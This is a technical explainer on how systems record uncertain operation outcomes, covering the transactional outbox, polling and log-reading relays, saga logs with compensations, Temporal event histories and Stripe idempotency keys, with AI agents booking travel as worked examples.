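| `ok` | The write took effect before the timeout, so the first read returned an old value | Violation (wrong) |
| `info` | The write may have taken effect between the two reads | No violation (right) |

A tester who treats timeouts as failures would report a bug that does not exist.

Recording every doubtful-looking error as `info` causes the opposite mistake. If the database had rejected B's write with a definite error and C had then read 2, that would be a real bug, but an `info` entry would hide it because the checker would allow for the write having taken effect. Unknown results also make checking harder, since twenty of them leave up to about a million combinations of which writes took effect, even before the checker considers when each one did.

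A checker can still find errors when operations with unknown outcomes are properly marked `info`. In Jepsen's *RethinkDB 2.2.3 reconfiguration*, a test of the RethinkDB database, a client read the value 0. The checker allowed each crashed operation to have happened or not, but still found no legal sequence of operations that could have produced that read.

### A third value and a rule for resolving it

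If a record allows only "done" and "failed", a program that has timed out has to guess, and both guesses gave a wrong verdict in the example. An accurate record therefore needs at least a third value, "unknown". A log that covers operations with several parts may need more values, as XA does for branches that partly committed.

Recording an outcome as "unknown" is of little use unless the record also supports a way to resolve it. An in-doubt participant can ask the coordinator, because its prepare record identifies both the coordinator and the transaction. The rule for resolving the outcome must also state when finding no record of an effect means that it did not happen and will not happen later. Under presumed abort, the participant treats the transaction as aborted if the coordinator has no record of it and is no longer working on it. Finding no $40 charge at 31 seconds was not enough,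 because the charge could still have committed later. Oracle's Transaction Guard rules out such late commits for database transactions. Without a similar guarantee from a service, the entry has to stay "unknown" until the effect appears or the service can confirm that the request will never run.

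## The transactional outbox: storing a message with the change that caused it

Two-phase commit works only if every participant can prepare a transaction and then wait for a decision. Most email and payment services can't do this, and neither can many message brokers, servers that store messages from one program and deliver them to others. Suppose an online shop's order service keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL database and announces each new one through Kafka, a widely used broker. The shipping service reads the announcements and packs the goods. Placing an order takes one write to the database and one to Kafka, and either can fail while the other succeeds. Engineers call this the dual-write problem.

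### Why neither order of writes is safe

If the order service commits first and crashes before it publishes, order 318 is in the database but the shipping service never receives the message. If the service publishes first and the transaction then rolls back, the shipping service packs goods for an order that does not exist. The software architecture site arc42 calls such a message a "ghost event". Publishing in the middle of the transaction causes the same problem, because Kafka delivers the message whether or not the transaction commits.

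Retrying doesn't help, because after a restart the order service can find order 318 in its database, but the database doesn't record whether the service announced the order.

A shared transaction would solve the problem if Kafka could join one. Decodable's *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* (2024) reported that Kafka could not yet do this, although its developers were working on it. The article also argues that two-phase commit would make the order service less available, since it could take orders only when both the database and Kafka were up. If each were up 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, the shop could take orders about 99.8% of the time.

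### One transaction, two rows

A transactional outbox is a table in which a service stores the messages it owes, in the same transaction as the change that caused them. A separate process, the relay, sends them later. The order service needs only its database:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO orders (id, customer_id, total_cents)
VALUES (318, 82, 4000);
INSERT INTO outbox (event_id, order_id, event_type, payload)
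VALUES ('e-9041', 318, 'order.created',
        '{"orderId": 318, "totalCents": 4000}');
COMMIT;
```

One commit record covers both rows, so after a crash either both survive or neither does. If they survive, the relay can send the message when it restarts. In Gray's method for cash dispensers, the transaction likewise records the action, and the system performs it only after the commit.

| Column | After the commit | After Kafka's acknowledgement |
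|---|---|---|
| `id` | 57 | 57 |
| `event_id` | e-9041 | e-9041 |
| `order_id` | 318 | 318 |
| `event_type` | order.created | order.created |
| `payload` | The full message | The full message |
| `created_at` | 10:00:00.0 | 10:00:00.0 |
| `published_at` | null | 10:00:00.4 |

The database fills in `id` and `created_at`, and the relay fills in `published_at`. *The Transactional Outbox Pattern*, a tutorial that builds the system in PostgreSQL, recommends storing the complete message instead of a pointer to the order. The order may change before the relay runs, and a message built from the changed row would be wrong about what happened at 10:00.

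The database cannot check that a developer remembered to write the message row, because an order missing its message looks the same as an order that needed none. *Pattern: Transactional outbox* (Richardson, 2025) lists the lack of this check as the method's main drawback.

### Polling the table or reading the log

A polling relay queries at regular intervals for rows whose `published_at` is null, sends each message and marks its row as published. A relay can instead read the database's write-ahead log, which already contains every committed insert. Debezium, an open-source program, does this and passes the changes to Kafka.

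| | Polling the table | Reading the log |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Up to the polling interval, half a second in the tutorial | Usually under 100 milliseconds |
| Order of messages | By row number, which can differ from commit order | Commit order |
| Load on the database | A query at each interval, plus an update or deletion for each message | No polling queries, but the log stays on disk until the relay has read it |
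| Record of what the relay sent | A mark on each row | The relay's position in the log |

PostgreSQL can also wake a polling relay when a transaction commits, which cuts the delay. The relay still has to poll, because it misses any notification that is sent while it is reconnecting.

Polling can put a severe load on the database. Each time the relay marks a row, the row's old version remains until a cleanup process removes it, and that process can't remove it while a long-running transaction might still need it. According to *PgQue Two Snapshots and a Diff*, the table then grows and every query on it slows down, which lengthens the backlog and slows the queries further. The post says that Heroku had this problem in 2015 and PlanetScale had it in 2026, at 800 jobs per second.

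With a log-reading relay, the service can insert the outbox row and delete it in the same transaction. The table stays empty, but the log still contains the insert. PostgreSQL's `pg_logical_emit_message()` function can also write a message to the log without any table, and Decodable recommends this for PostgreSQL users. With either method, nobody can later query an outbox table to find out whether the message about order 318 went out.

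A stalled relay is also more dangerous when it reads the log. morling.dev's *Mastering Postgres Replication Slots* explains that PostgreSQL keeps the log until the reader acknowledges it, so a stalled relay can fill the disk. An administrator can limit how much PostgreSQL keeps, but a relay that falls behind that limit loses its unread messages unless the outbox table still holds them.

### How a polling relay skips messages

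Some polling relays remember the highest row number they have processed and ask for anything above it, instead of marking rows. *Fun with Multiversion Concurrency Control* (Giancola, 2020) describes how this lost events at Precision Nutrition, a coaching company. Errors began to appear after the code had run in production for a few weeks. The logs showed that a reader had processed events 185, 186 and 189 but not 187 and 188, which were in the table.

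1. Transaction A inserted events 187 and 188 and kept running.
2. Transaction B inserted event 189 and committed.
3. The reader asked for events above 186, received only 189, and remembered 189.
4. Transaction A committed, so 187 and 188 became visible. The reader was now asking only for events above 189.

PostgreSQL assigns a row's number when a transaction inserts it, but other programs can't see the row until the transaction commits. The reader can't just wait for 187 to appear, because PostgreSQL does not reuse a number if its transaction rolls back. In Giancola's table about 0.6% of the numbers were permanently missing, so a reader that waited for each number in turn would soon have stopped forever. A gap can mean that a transaction rolled back or that it hasn't committed yet, so it is as ambiguous as a missing commit record.

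The tutorial suggests ignoring rows less than two seconds old, because most transactions have finished by then. This makes a wrong order rarer but doesn't rule it out. One reply in *Can Postgres Not Do This Safely*, a pgsql-general mailing-list thread about the same bug, gives the example of a transaction that inserts its row and then waits five minutes to commit.

Dudycz (2022), in *How Postgres sequences issues can impact your messaging guarantees*, gives a fix that does not depend on timing. Each outbox row also stores the ID of the transaction that wrote it, and the relay's query gets an extra condition:

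```sql
AND transaction_id < pg_snapshot_xmin(pg_current_snapshot())
```

The function returns the lowest transaction ID that is still running. Every transaction with a lower ID has finished, so its rows are either visible already or never will be. The relay must also track its progress by transaction ID. Suppose transaction 128 wrote row 12 and committed, while transaction 129 wrote row 11 and is still running. The condition lets row 12 through. If the relay then saves its position as row 12, it will skip row 11 when transaction 129 commits, but if it saves transaction 128, it will find row 11.

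With this method, one slow transaction that has written anything, even to an unrelated table, delays every message from later transactions. PgQue, a queue that runs inside PostgreSQL, uses a related method. About once a second it records which transactions have finished, and each batch contains the events from transactions that finished between two such records. Events usually arrive after one or two seconds, and readers never have to update the event rows.

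A relay that looks for unmarked rows would not have lost events 187 and 188. It would have sent 189 first and found the other two at the next poll. Most receivers need messages in sequence only when they are about the same thing, such as one customer's purchase. Debezium's *Outbox Event Router* therefore passes that thing's ID to Kafka as a key, and Kafka keeps messages with the same key in sequence.

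### A crash between sending and marking

Suppose the relay sends row 57, Kafka stores the message and acknowledges it, and the relay crashes before it fills in `published_at`. When the relay restarts, it finds `published_at` still empty and sends the message again. It also resends the message if Kafka stores it but the acknowledgement gets lost.

The relay writes to both Kafka and the outbox table, so it has a dual-write problem of its own. If it marked the row first and then crashed, the message would be lost and the table would show it as sent. If it sends first and then crashes, the message may arrive twice. A receiver can detect a repeat by its `event_id` but can't detect a message that never arrives, so relays send first and keep sending until they have recorded an acknowledgement. This gives at-least-once delivery, in which every message arrives but some arrive more than once.

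Debezium behaves the same way. ShiftMag's *How to Survive Database Failover* describes a failure that occurs after an event reaches Kafka but before Debezium durably records its position in the log. After the restart, Debezium can send the event again.

At-least-once delivery also assumes that the relay never stops retrying. The tutorial's relay stops after ten attempts at a message, so that it doesn't retry a malformed one forever, and it roughly doubles the wait after each failure. With the tutorial's settings, the ten attempts take about 85 minutes. If Kafka were down for two hours, the messages from about the first half hour would still be in the table afterwards, but the relay would no longer try to send them. The tutorial therefore advises setting an alert for messages that reach the limit.

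### Removing duplicates at the receiver

The shipping service can make repeats harmless by keeping a table of the message IDs it has processed, with a rule that no ID may appear twice:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO processed_messages (event_id) VALUES ('e-9041');
INSERT INTO shipments (order_id) VALUES (318);
COMMIT;
```

When the message arrives again, the first insert fails, the transaction rolls back, and the service acknowledges the message to Kafka. Both inserts have to be in one transaction. If the service committed the ID first and crashed before creating the shipment, it would discard the repeat and never ship the goods. If it created the shipment first, a crash before it recorded the ID could lead to two shipments. The service must also commit the transaction before it acknowledges the message, because a crash between the two steps could otherwise lose the shipment.

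Helland (2007) points out in *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* that if the sender expects a reply, the receiver must answer a repeated message with the same reply as before, because the sender may never have got the first one.

The list of IDs grows with every message, and a service that deletes old ones may fail to recognise a late repeat. Decodable proposes instead storing only the highest position seen so far in the sender's database log, and discarding any message at or below it. This works only if positions arrive in increasing order. Debezium's *LSNs in replication slots are not monotonically increasing*, a bug report, explains that with parallel transactions they may not, because a transaction that starts first can have a lower position and still commit last. The receiver would then discard a message it had never seen. Using the position of the transaction's commit record should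 avoid this, but a transaction can contain several messages, so the receiver would also need each message's place within it.

None of this protects an effect outside the receiver's own database. If the shipping service prints a label and crashes before it commits, it will print another when the message arrives again. Bernstein, Hsu and Mann (1990), in *Implementing Recoverable Requests Using Queues*, describe a solution for what they call testable devices, such as ticket printers, whose state a program can read. Before it asks for a reply, the program reads the number of the next ticket and has the queue store it. After a crash, the program compares the stored number with the printer's current one. If they differ, the ticket has already been printed.

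### What each mark proves

Someone who is trying to find out what happened to order 318 may find any of the following:

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An outbox row without a sent mark | The order committed, and the service owes the message | Whether the relay has already sent it |
| An outbox row with a sent mark | Kafka accepted the message at least once | Whether the shipping service read it or acted on it |
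| The message's ID in the shipping service's table | The shipping service's transaction committed, including the shipment row | Whether anyone packed or posted the goods |

A missing sent mark is the easiest of these to misread. It usually means the relay hasn't reached the row yet, but after a crash or a lost acknowledgement, the message may already have arrived. Anyone who resends the message by hand should therefore keep the original `event_id` so that the receiver can discard a duplicate.

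A missing row proves little, because the transaction may have rolled back or may still be running, the developer may have forgotten the second insert, or a cleanup job may have deleted the row. The tutorial therefore keeps sent rows for seven days. If another team says it never received an event, the row shows that the broker accepted it.

A crash can also erase a message that the outbox has marked as sent, if the broker acknowledged the message before storing it safely, as PostgreSQL does with commits when `synchronous_commit` is off.

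### Where the pattern came from

Bernstein and colleagues studied programs that send requests to a transaction server and may lose the request or the reply in a crash. They gave the client and the server each a durable queue. In a single transaction, the server takes a request from its queue, does the work and places the reply in the client's queue. An abort returns the request to the server's queue and discards the reply. Placing the reply in the client's queue is the same step as inserting the outbox row.

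The client gives every request an ID. When it reconnects after a crash, the system returns the ID of the last request it received and the ID of the request that its last reply answered. The client uses these IDs to work out whether to resend the request or wait for a reply. The system processes each request exactly once, and the client processes each reply at least once. Clients can also keep requests in a local queue and move them to the server's queue when the network allows, which is the job of a relay.

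This design needs a queue that can take part in the server's transaction. Helland's 2007 paper described applications too large for transactions that span machines. If such an application sent a message and then aborted its transaction, it would have "no memory of causing something to happen and yet it does happen". Helland therefore required messages to be queued inside the transaction, and assumed that any message might arrive more than once or out of order. Most programmers now know Richardson's version, which a 2018 book develops further. It uses an ordinary table as the queue, so it works with any database that has transactions.

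### Which agent actions can wait in an outbox

Suppose an agent has to book a flight for an employee, enter the cost in the company's expense database and email the itinerary. The agent writes the email to the outbox table in the same transaction as the expense entry, and the relay sends it once that transaction has committed. If the agent abandons the task before the commit, the transaction rolls back and nobody receives an itinerary for a trip whose cost was never recorded.

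The taxi payment can wait too, as long as no later step depends on its success. The bank may refuse it after the agent has moved on, so the refusal has to come back as a new message that somebody handles. The relay may also send the payment twice, so the bank needs an idempotency key to recognise the repeat.

The agent can't defer the flight booking, because it needs the price for the expense entry and the booking reference for the email. The relay would book the flight only after the transaction commits, but the agent can't complete the transaction without the price, so neither could proceed. For the same reason, the agent can't defer searching for flights or reading a file. Nor can it defer creating a folder when the next command moves files into it, as in Gupta's session with Gemini CLI.

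Bernstein and colleagues discuss requests that need further input partway through. One solution is to split the work into several transactions. The first writes the booking request to the outbox and commits. The airline's reply arrives as a message and starts a second transaction, which enters the price. Each step is then safe against crashes, but once the first transaction has committed, the agent can no longer abandon the whole task by rolling back, and calling off the trip means cancelling a real booking.

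An email can be cancelled by deleting its outbox row if the relay has not started on it. This gives a person time to review what an agent is about to send, and some agent runtimes hold back external effects for this purpose. But a row not yet marked as sent may belong to a message that has already gone out. The relay must therefore mark a row as claimed before sending the message, and only rows that no relay has ever claimed are safe to cancel.

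Because sending is deferred, the itinerary is still in a table, unsent, when the agent finishes. If the email tool returns "sent", the agent will tell the employee something false, but if it returns "queued" with the row's ID, the agent can report that accurately and anyone can look the row up later. An agent that checks the mailbox's Sent folder straight away will find nothing, and if the tool didn't return "queued", it may conclude that the email failed and write a second one. The receiver's table of message IDs would not catch this duplicate, because the second email would have a new ID.

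The pattern also requires the change and the message to be stored in the same database. If an agent moves files on a laptop and then emails a colleague to say so, no transaction covers both. The agent can write the email to an outbox, but the outbox row does not prove that the files moved.

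## Saga logs: recording each step and its compensation

An agent that calls off a half-booked trip has to cancel the bookings it has already made. If it crashes before it finishes, it needs a record of which bookings it still has to cancel. A saga log provides this by recording which steps of a multi-step operation committed and which of those the program has since compensated.

In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed sagas to deal with long-lived transactions. A transaction that runs for hours holds database resources throughout and delays the more common short transactions. A saga splits it into a sequence of ordinary transactions and lets other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the sequence completes or compensating transactions run to "amend a partial execution".

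Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, compared a saga with a single transaction in a simulated shop, where each order reserved a bicycle, checked the customer's credit, took payment and arranged delivery. One version ran all four steps in a single PostgreSQL transaction, and the saga ran each step in its own transaction with a compensation. With a one-second payment step and 20 workers competing for the popular models, the saga completed 15.9 orders per second and the single transaction 2.0. With one worker and no delay, the single transaction was faster (43.7 orders per second against 24.0) because it committed once instead of four times. Sagas are therefore worth using mainly when steps are slow or many programs need the same rows. Bookings with airlines and hotels are slow, and they can't share a transaction anyway.

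### A trip that fails at the third step

Suppose a program called the coordinator books a trip in four steps: a $400 flight, a $250 hotel room, a rental car, and an email with the itinerary. Each booking has a compensation that cancels it. The third step fails because the rental company has no cars.

The log below uses the entry types of Steno, an open-source saga library whose source code is published as docs.rs' *steno 0.4.1*.

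| Entry | Step | Type | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight | started | |
| 2 | Flight | succeeded | Booking F-71, $400 |
| 3 | Hotel | started | |
| 4 | Hotel | succeeded | Booking H-20, $250 |
| 5 | Car | started | |
| 6 | Car | failed | No cars available |
| 7 | Hotel | undo started | |
| 8 | Hotel | undo finished | |
| 9 | Flight | undo started | |
| 10 | Flight | undo finished | |

The "started" entries are intent records. Each "succeeded" entry also stores the step's output, here the booking reference, because the coordinator needs it to cancel the booking later. The car step has no undo entries because Steno assumes that a failed step changed nothing. The email step has no entries because the coordinator never reached it.

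Compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Oxide, which develops Steno to manage its server racks, gives the example of a travel service that stores each booking under a trip record. The program creates that record first, so it has to delete it last.

Going backwards in this way is called backward recovery. Temporal's *Getting started with small step operational semantics*, a blog post about sagas, contrasts it with forward recovery, in which the program carries on, usually by retrying. If the coordinator had crashed just after entry 4, the trip itself would still have been fine, and after a restart the coordinator could have read both booking references from the log and gone on to book the car. This works only if the log contains everything the remaining steps need.

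After entry 10 the employee has no bookings, and the charges and refunds add up to zero. The log still has to keep entries 2 and 4, because the card statement will show both the charges and the refunds. If the coordinator deleted the "succeeded" entry when it cancelled the flight, anyone checking the statement would find a charge with no matching booking. A log that stored only each step's current state could also overwrite the booking reference and the amount with "undone".

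Steno keeps both entries, but its "undo finished" entry has no field for output, so the refund's reference number and amount would have to be stored elsewhere. When Steno reloads a log after a restart, it also sorts the entries by type, with all the "started" entries first, which makes the log a poor guide to the order of events. According to a comment in the code, this is enough for recovery but disappointing for debugging.

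### When a compensation runs twice

Suppose the coordinator writes entry 7 and sends the hotel a cancellation. The hotel cancels the room and refunds $250, but the coordinator crashes before it writes entry 8. After the restart, the log ends at entry 7, just as it would if the coordinator had crashed before sending the cancellation. So the coordinator must send the cancellation again, or the room could stay booked.

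If the compensation is "refund $250 to this card", repeating it gives the employee $500 for a $250 room. If it is "cancel booking H-20", the hotel can recognise that it has already done so. However, a hotel system that deletes cancelled bookings may answer the repeated request with "no such booking", and a coordinator that treats every error as a failure would then record the successful cancellation as failed. Oxide's guidance notes that a deleted record looks the same as one that never existed, so making a deletion repeatable may require marking the record as deleted and keeping it.

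Steno accepts only one "undo started" entry per step, so running the cancellation again adds nothing to the log. Entries 7 and 8 show that the cancellation ran at least once, but not how many requests the hotel received.

A saga coordinator can't write its log entry numbers into the hotel's database the way ARIES writes them into its own pages, so it depends on the hotel's system to recognise repeated requests.

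### When a compensation cannot succeed

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) requires a compensation to complete once the system has decided to run it. A program can either commit or abort the original transaction, but aborting the compensation would make no sense. Oxide states the same rule as "Undo actions must never fail."

Suppose the hotel's free cancellation period ended at noon and the hotel refuses the refund. Steno writes "undo failed" and accepts no further entry for that step. The saga is stuck and can't go forward or back. The coordinator had not yet cancelled the flight, so the employee has a flight and a room but no car, and no program is working on the problem. In an account of its years of running sagas, Oxide reports that someone from support then has to work out which actions and undo actions succeeded and devise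 a repair for that case.

Other systems retry failed compensations. Red Hat's *Saga EIP*, which documents the saga feature of the Apache Camel integration software, describes one such service. Retrying works when the hotel's system is down for ten minutes, but not when the hotel refuses the request. At Oxide, endless retries left some sagas hung while trying to reach a service that no longer existed. Oxide's automatic software update waits for every running saga to finish, so one hung saga could block the update of the whole system.

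Stonebraker and colleagues suggest giving each step a sequence of remedies, for example a few retries, then an alternative step, then handing the problem to a person. For this trip, the alternative might be a train ticket instead of the car, so the hotel wouldn't need to be cancelled.

A better remedy is often to define the compensation so that it can always finish. "Get the $250 back" becomes impossible after noon, but "cancel the room and record what the hotel refunded" remains possible. The log entry then needs the amount, because "undo finished" alone would hide a $250 loss. Oxide uses a similar approach when it deletes a virtual disk. A failed deletion may already have destroyed part of the disk, so the compensation cannot restore it. Instead, it marks the disk as faulted, which allows users to try deleting it again.

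### A timeout is not a failed step

The rental company in the example gave a definite answer. If the request had timed out, the car might have been booked, and logging the step as "failed" would be a mistake. The coordinator does not compensate failed steps, so it would cancel the flight and the hotel but not the car. Steno has no entry type for an unknown outcome, and the closest is a "started" entry with no result after it.

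Oxide discovered this problem in its own code in late 2022. When its engineers wrote their account of running sagas, they still found several database queries that reported every error as a failure. Their rule is to repeat the request until the result is known, unless the service is permanently gone. If the car turns out to be booked, the saga continues to the email step without cancelling anything.

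If a coordinator stops waiting for a booking and sends a cancellation, the cancellation may be processed first. The rental company would find nothing to cancel, report this, and then process the delayed booking. arc42's *Saga pattern* describes this kind of failure, in which a step times out and then succeeds after its compensation, such as "a charge landing after its refund". Oxide therefore requires that an action that runs after its undo leave the same result as if the undo had run last. The coordinator can't ensure this alone, but the rental company could do its part by storing the cancellation under the booking's ID and refusing any later request with that ID. Oracle's Transaction Guard does something similar when it blocks a transaction ID.

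A step that makes several changes can also partly succeed. If the hotel step books two rooms and the second request fails, Steno records the whole step as failed and does not cancel the first room. Oxide's engineers call this one of the most common mistakes in writing sagas. They usually give each change its own step. When they don't know the number of changes in advance, they attach the undo action to an earlier step that does nothing itself, so that the undo runs even if the step making the changes fails.

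### What other people see in the meantime

A saga lacks isolation, the property that hides a transaction's unfinished work from other transactions. Each step commits separately, so other customers see the hotel room as taken while the saga is running, even if the coordinator cancels the booking ten minutes later. The compensation doesn't undo anything those customers did because the room looked taken.

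Korth and colleagues examined when the result of compensation is acceptable. They call a transaction that read the compensated transaction's changes a dependent transaction. Compensation is sound if the final state is the same as if the dependent transactions had run alone. In their airline example, where compensation is not sound, a flight has 100 seats, 95 are reserved, and the airline has turned away 10 requests.

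1. A customer reserves the last five seats.
2. Another customer asks for three seats, and the airline turns the request away.
3. The first customer's reservation is cancelled by compensation.

| | Reserved seats | Requests turned away |
|---|---|---|
| After the compensation | 95 | 11 |
| If the first customer had never booked | 98 | 10 |

The second customer has no seats on a flight with five free. Korth and colleagues nevertheless consider this outcome "intuitively acceptable". The database is consistent, since the flight is not overbooked, and the first reservation is gone. They define weaker forms of soundness for such cases, in which the two final states need only share chosen properties, such as not being overbooked. Whether that is good enough depends on the application. An airline could also have the compensation offer the free seats to people on a waiting list after reversing the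 reservation.

Full soundness is possible when the compensation commutes with the dependent transactions, meaning that their order makes no difference. Stonebraker and colleagues mention a 10% raise followed by a $5 raise. If a $1,000 salary is raised by 10% in error and then by $5, it becomes $1,105. Subtracting the $100 recorded in the log gives $1,005, which is what the salary would have been without the mistake. Dividing by 1.1 gives $1,004.55, which is wrong. If the $5 raise was the mistake and came before the 10% raise, the salary becomes $1,105.50, and subtracting $5 leaves $1,100.50 instead of $1,100. The log therefore has to record amounts, but these are not always enough, because subtraction commutes with addition but not with a percentage increase.

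These calculations don't cover some effects. When a customer returns goods, the shop may already have ordered replacements from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list. Korth and colleagues let the shop's policy determine whether the compensation also reverses these effects, and whether the customer gets a refund or store credit.

Programs can limit the exposure by labelling unfinished work. Oxide gives a new resource the state "creating" and changes it to "ready" in one of the last steps. Another saga may delete the resource only when it is ready, so the two sagas can't interfere with each other. A hotel could similarly mark a provisional hold so that staff can distinguish it from a confirmed booking.

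### The point of no return

Suppose the $400 fare is non-refundable. Booking the flight first is now a bad idea, because a missing hotel room or car would waste $400. The coordinator can put the steps in a safer order:

| Order | Step | Kind of step | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hotel room | Can be compensated | Stop, with nothing to cancel |
| 2 | Rental car | Can be compensated | Cancel the room |
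| 3 | Non-refundable flight | Point of no return | Cancel the car and the room |
| 4 | Email with the itinerary | Can be retried until it succeeds | Try again |

The flight is the saga's pivot, the step that decides whether the trip goes ahead. The saga can compensate for its completed steps until the airline confirms the flight, after which it can only continue forward. The confirmation plays much the same role as a commit record.

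arc42 advises that an irreversible action should be either the pivot or a step that can be retried. Stonebraker and colleagues are stricter and want the irreversible step to come last. Under their rule, the email would become a separate workflow. arc42's version is more practical here, because nothing after the pivot will ever need undoing. It does assume that the later steps eventually succeed. If the employee's address is wrong, no number of retries will deliver the itinerary, and the log should show a booked trip with an undelivered email.

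If the airline's reply gets lost, the coordinator can't determine whether the saga has passed the pivot. It can't safely cancel the room, because the employee may have a flight, and it can't send the itinerary either. Like a bank that has voted yes in two-phase commit, it has to hold the other bookings until it can confirm whether the flight was booked.

Oxide's disk deletion saga ran its steps in the wrong order. Only the second step could be undone. When a later step failed, the saga reversed the second step. But the first step had already removed the user's ability to request the deletion, so nobody could start the saga again.

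### Durable execution

Durable execution applies the saga log to whole programs. A platform saves the result of each step and, if the program crashes, resumes it from the last completed step. The programmer writes ordinary code, including any compensations, and the platform keeps the log. Stonebraker and colleagues describe AI agents as a popular current market for durable execution. They thought the agents of 2025 mostly gathered information without changing stored data, but they expected this to change.

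The DBOS platform stores its saga log in PostgreSQL. When a step changes data in the same database, DBOS commits the change and the log entry in one transaction, so the entry exists if and only if the change does. This is the same technique as the transactional outbox. It does not cover calls to external services, such as an airline's booking system. If such a call gets no answer, DBOS usually has to send it again and rely on the airline to ignore the repeat. DBOS also logs each compensation as its own step, so after a crash it can determine which compensations remain.

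Temporal, another such platform, calls its log an event history. The program that describes the whole trip is a workflow, and each step that deals with the outside world, such as booking the hotel, is an activity. A worker, which is a process run by the application's owner, executes the code. The Temporal Service keeps the history, to which it only ever adds entries. Temporal's *Events and Event History* sets out when it writes each event:

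| What happens | Activity events added to the history |
|---|---|
| The workflow reaches the hotel step | `ActivityTaskScheduled` |
| A worker picks up the step and runs it | None yet |
| An attempt fails or takes too long, and a retry will follow | None |
| An attempt succeeds | `ActivityTaskStarted` and `ActivityTaskCompleted`, together |
| An attempt fails, and no retry will follow | `ActivityTaskStarted` and `ActivityTaskFailed`, together |
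| Time runs out, and no retry will follow | `ActivityTaskTimedOut` |

While the hotel step is running, the history therefore contains only the scheduled event. It looks the same whether the step is waiting for a worker, a worker is contacting the hotel, or four attempts have failed and a fifth is due. In *Activity started without corresponding event in execution history*, a thread on Temporal's forum, a user was puzzled to find a worker running an activity that the history showed only as scheduled. A reader who takes a missing `ActivityTaskStarted` to mean that nobody has contacted the hotel could book a second room.

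Temporal delays the started event because an activity that kept failing would otherwise fill the history with its attempts, according to a reply in another forum thread, *When does Temporal write the ActivityTaskStarted event into workflow history?* The event it eventually writes describes only the last attempt, giving its number and the previous attempt's failure. If attempt 1 timed out after the hotel had taken the booking and attempt 2 booked another room, the history shows one success, on attempt 2.

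The events also record less than their names suggest. `ActivityTaskStarted` marks when the service handed the task to a worker, before the code ran. `ActivityTaskCompleted` means the activity's code returned without an error, so if the code ignored an error message from the hotel, the history would still show a completed step. After `ActivityTaskTimedOut`, the hotel may or may not have made the booking. If the workflow compensates only completed steps, that room could stay booked, so the workflow should also compensate timed-out steps, using a cancellation that does no harm if there was no booking.

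Temporal has no special event for a compensation. It records a hotel cancellation as another activity, with its own scheduled, started and completed events. The original booking's events stay in the history, but a reader has to recognise from the activity's name that the cancellation undoes the booking.

### What replay does with the history

If a worker crashes partway through the trip workflow, another worker rebuilds the workflow's state by replay. It runs the workflow code again from the beginning, and Temporal's library supplies the recorded results of completed activities instead of running them again. When the code reaches the flight booking, the library finds the completed event and returns booking F-71 without contacting the airline. If the history has only a scheduled event for the hotel, the workflow waits for that activity's result and does not schedule another. Once it has caught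 up, the workflow continues as if the crash had not happened.

Replay works only if the code makes the same decisions each time. A random booking ID generated during replay would differ from the original, so Temporal lets a workflow record such a value once and reuse it. If a developer adds a travel insurance step before the hotel booking while the trip workflow is in progress, the code no longer matches the history, and the replay fails.

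Oxide had a related problem with Steno, which stores a saga's list of steps when the saga begins. A saga that started before a software update would continue without any step that the update had added. Oxide therefore advises its engineers to consider background tasks for new work. A background task compares the actual state with the intended state, takes one step towards the intended state, and checks again later. It handles bugs and updates better because it relies on current facts instead of an old plan, but it is less useful for reconstructing the past. For the cancelled trip, it would find no flight and nothing left to do, with no sign that the airline had ever charged $400.

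An event history can also end halfway through a saga. If someone cancels a Temporal workflow, its code can still cancel the bookings before it exits, but if someone terminates it, the code does not run again and no compensation happens. Temporal itself terminates a workflow whose history exceeds 51,200 events. A long-running workflow can avoid this by closing its current run and starting a new one with an empty history, but it must pass along the booking references, which the new run needs to cancel the bookings.

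## Retrying after a lost reply: idempotency keys, read-backs and what agents do

A saga coordinator that crashes while cancelling a hotel room has to resend the cancellation and depend on the hotel's system to recognise the repeat. An agent whose $40 charge has timed out has the same problem. Many services handle this with an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the service carries it out at most once, even if it arrives several times. The `event_id` that let the shipping service discard repeated messages did the same job.

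### What an idempotency key promises

*Idempotent requests*, a page in the payment company Stripe's documentation, recommends a long random string as the key. If the agent sends a key with the $40 charge and gets no reply, it can send the same request again with the same key. In version 1 of its API, Stripe saves the status code and content of the first response under the key and returns them for every repeat.

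| What the caller sends | What Stripe does (version 1) |
|---|---|
| The same request and key, after the first request has finished | Returns the saved response, with a header that marks it as a replay |
| The same request and key, while the first request is still running | Returns a conflict error, after which the caller should wait and use the same key again |
| The same key with $50 instead of $40 | Returns an error, because the details don't match |
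| The same request and key, after Stripe turned the first request away for exceeding a rate limit | Runs it, because Stripe saves nothing until it starts the work |
| The same request with a new key | Charges the card again |
| The same request and key, after Stripe has deleted the key | Charges the card again |

An agent that retries with the same idempotency key doesn't need to know whether the original request is still stuck in a queue. Whichever copy runs first makes the charge, and the other gets a conflict error or the saved response.

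Stripe keeps a key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it. An agent that stored its key on Friday evening and retried on Monday could charge the customer twice. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises callers not to retry more than 24 hours after the original request, with either the old key or a new one, and to look up the charge instead. If they still can't tell whether it went through, they should contact Stripe support before repeating the payment.

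The key also has to survive a restart of the program that made it. Stripe's client libraries can generate keys and retry automatically, but an application that retries after a restart must have stored the key itself. Saving the key and the request details before sending the request creates an intent record.

An idempotency key can prevent a second charge, but the merchant may still not know whether the first one went through. If Stripe returns a 500 error (a fault on its own servers), the charge may or may not exist. Version 1 of its API saves errors too, so a retry with the same key returns the same 500 for as long as Stripe keeps the key, and a retry with a new key could charge the card twice. After an incident, Stripe tries to repair such operations and notifies the merchant's server of anything this creates, but the saved 500 doesn't change and Stripe doesn't promise to resolve every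 case. It advises merchants to attach their own order number to each charge so they can match a charge that turns up later to an order.

In version 2 of Stripe's API, when a caller repeats a failed request with the same idempotency key, Stripe tries to finish the work and returns an updated response. The idempotency window is 30 days, compared with 24 hours in version 1.

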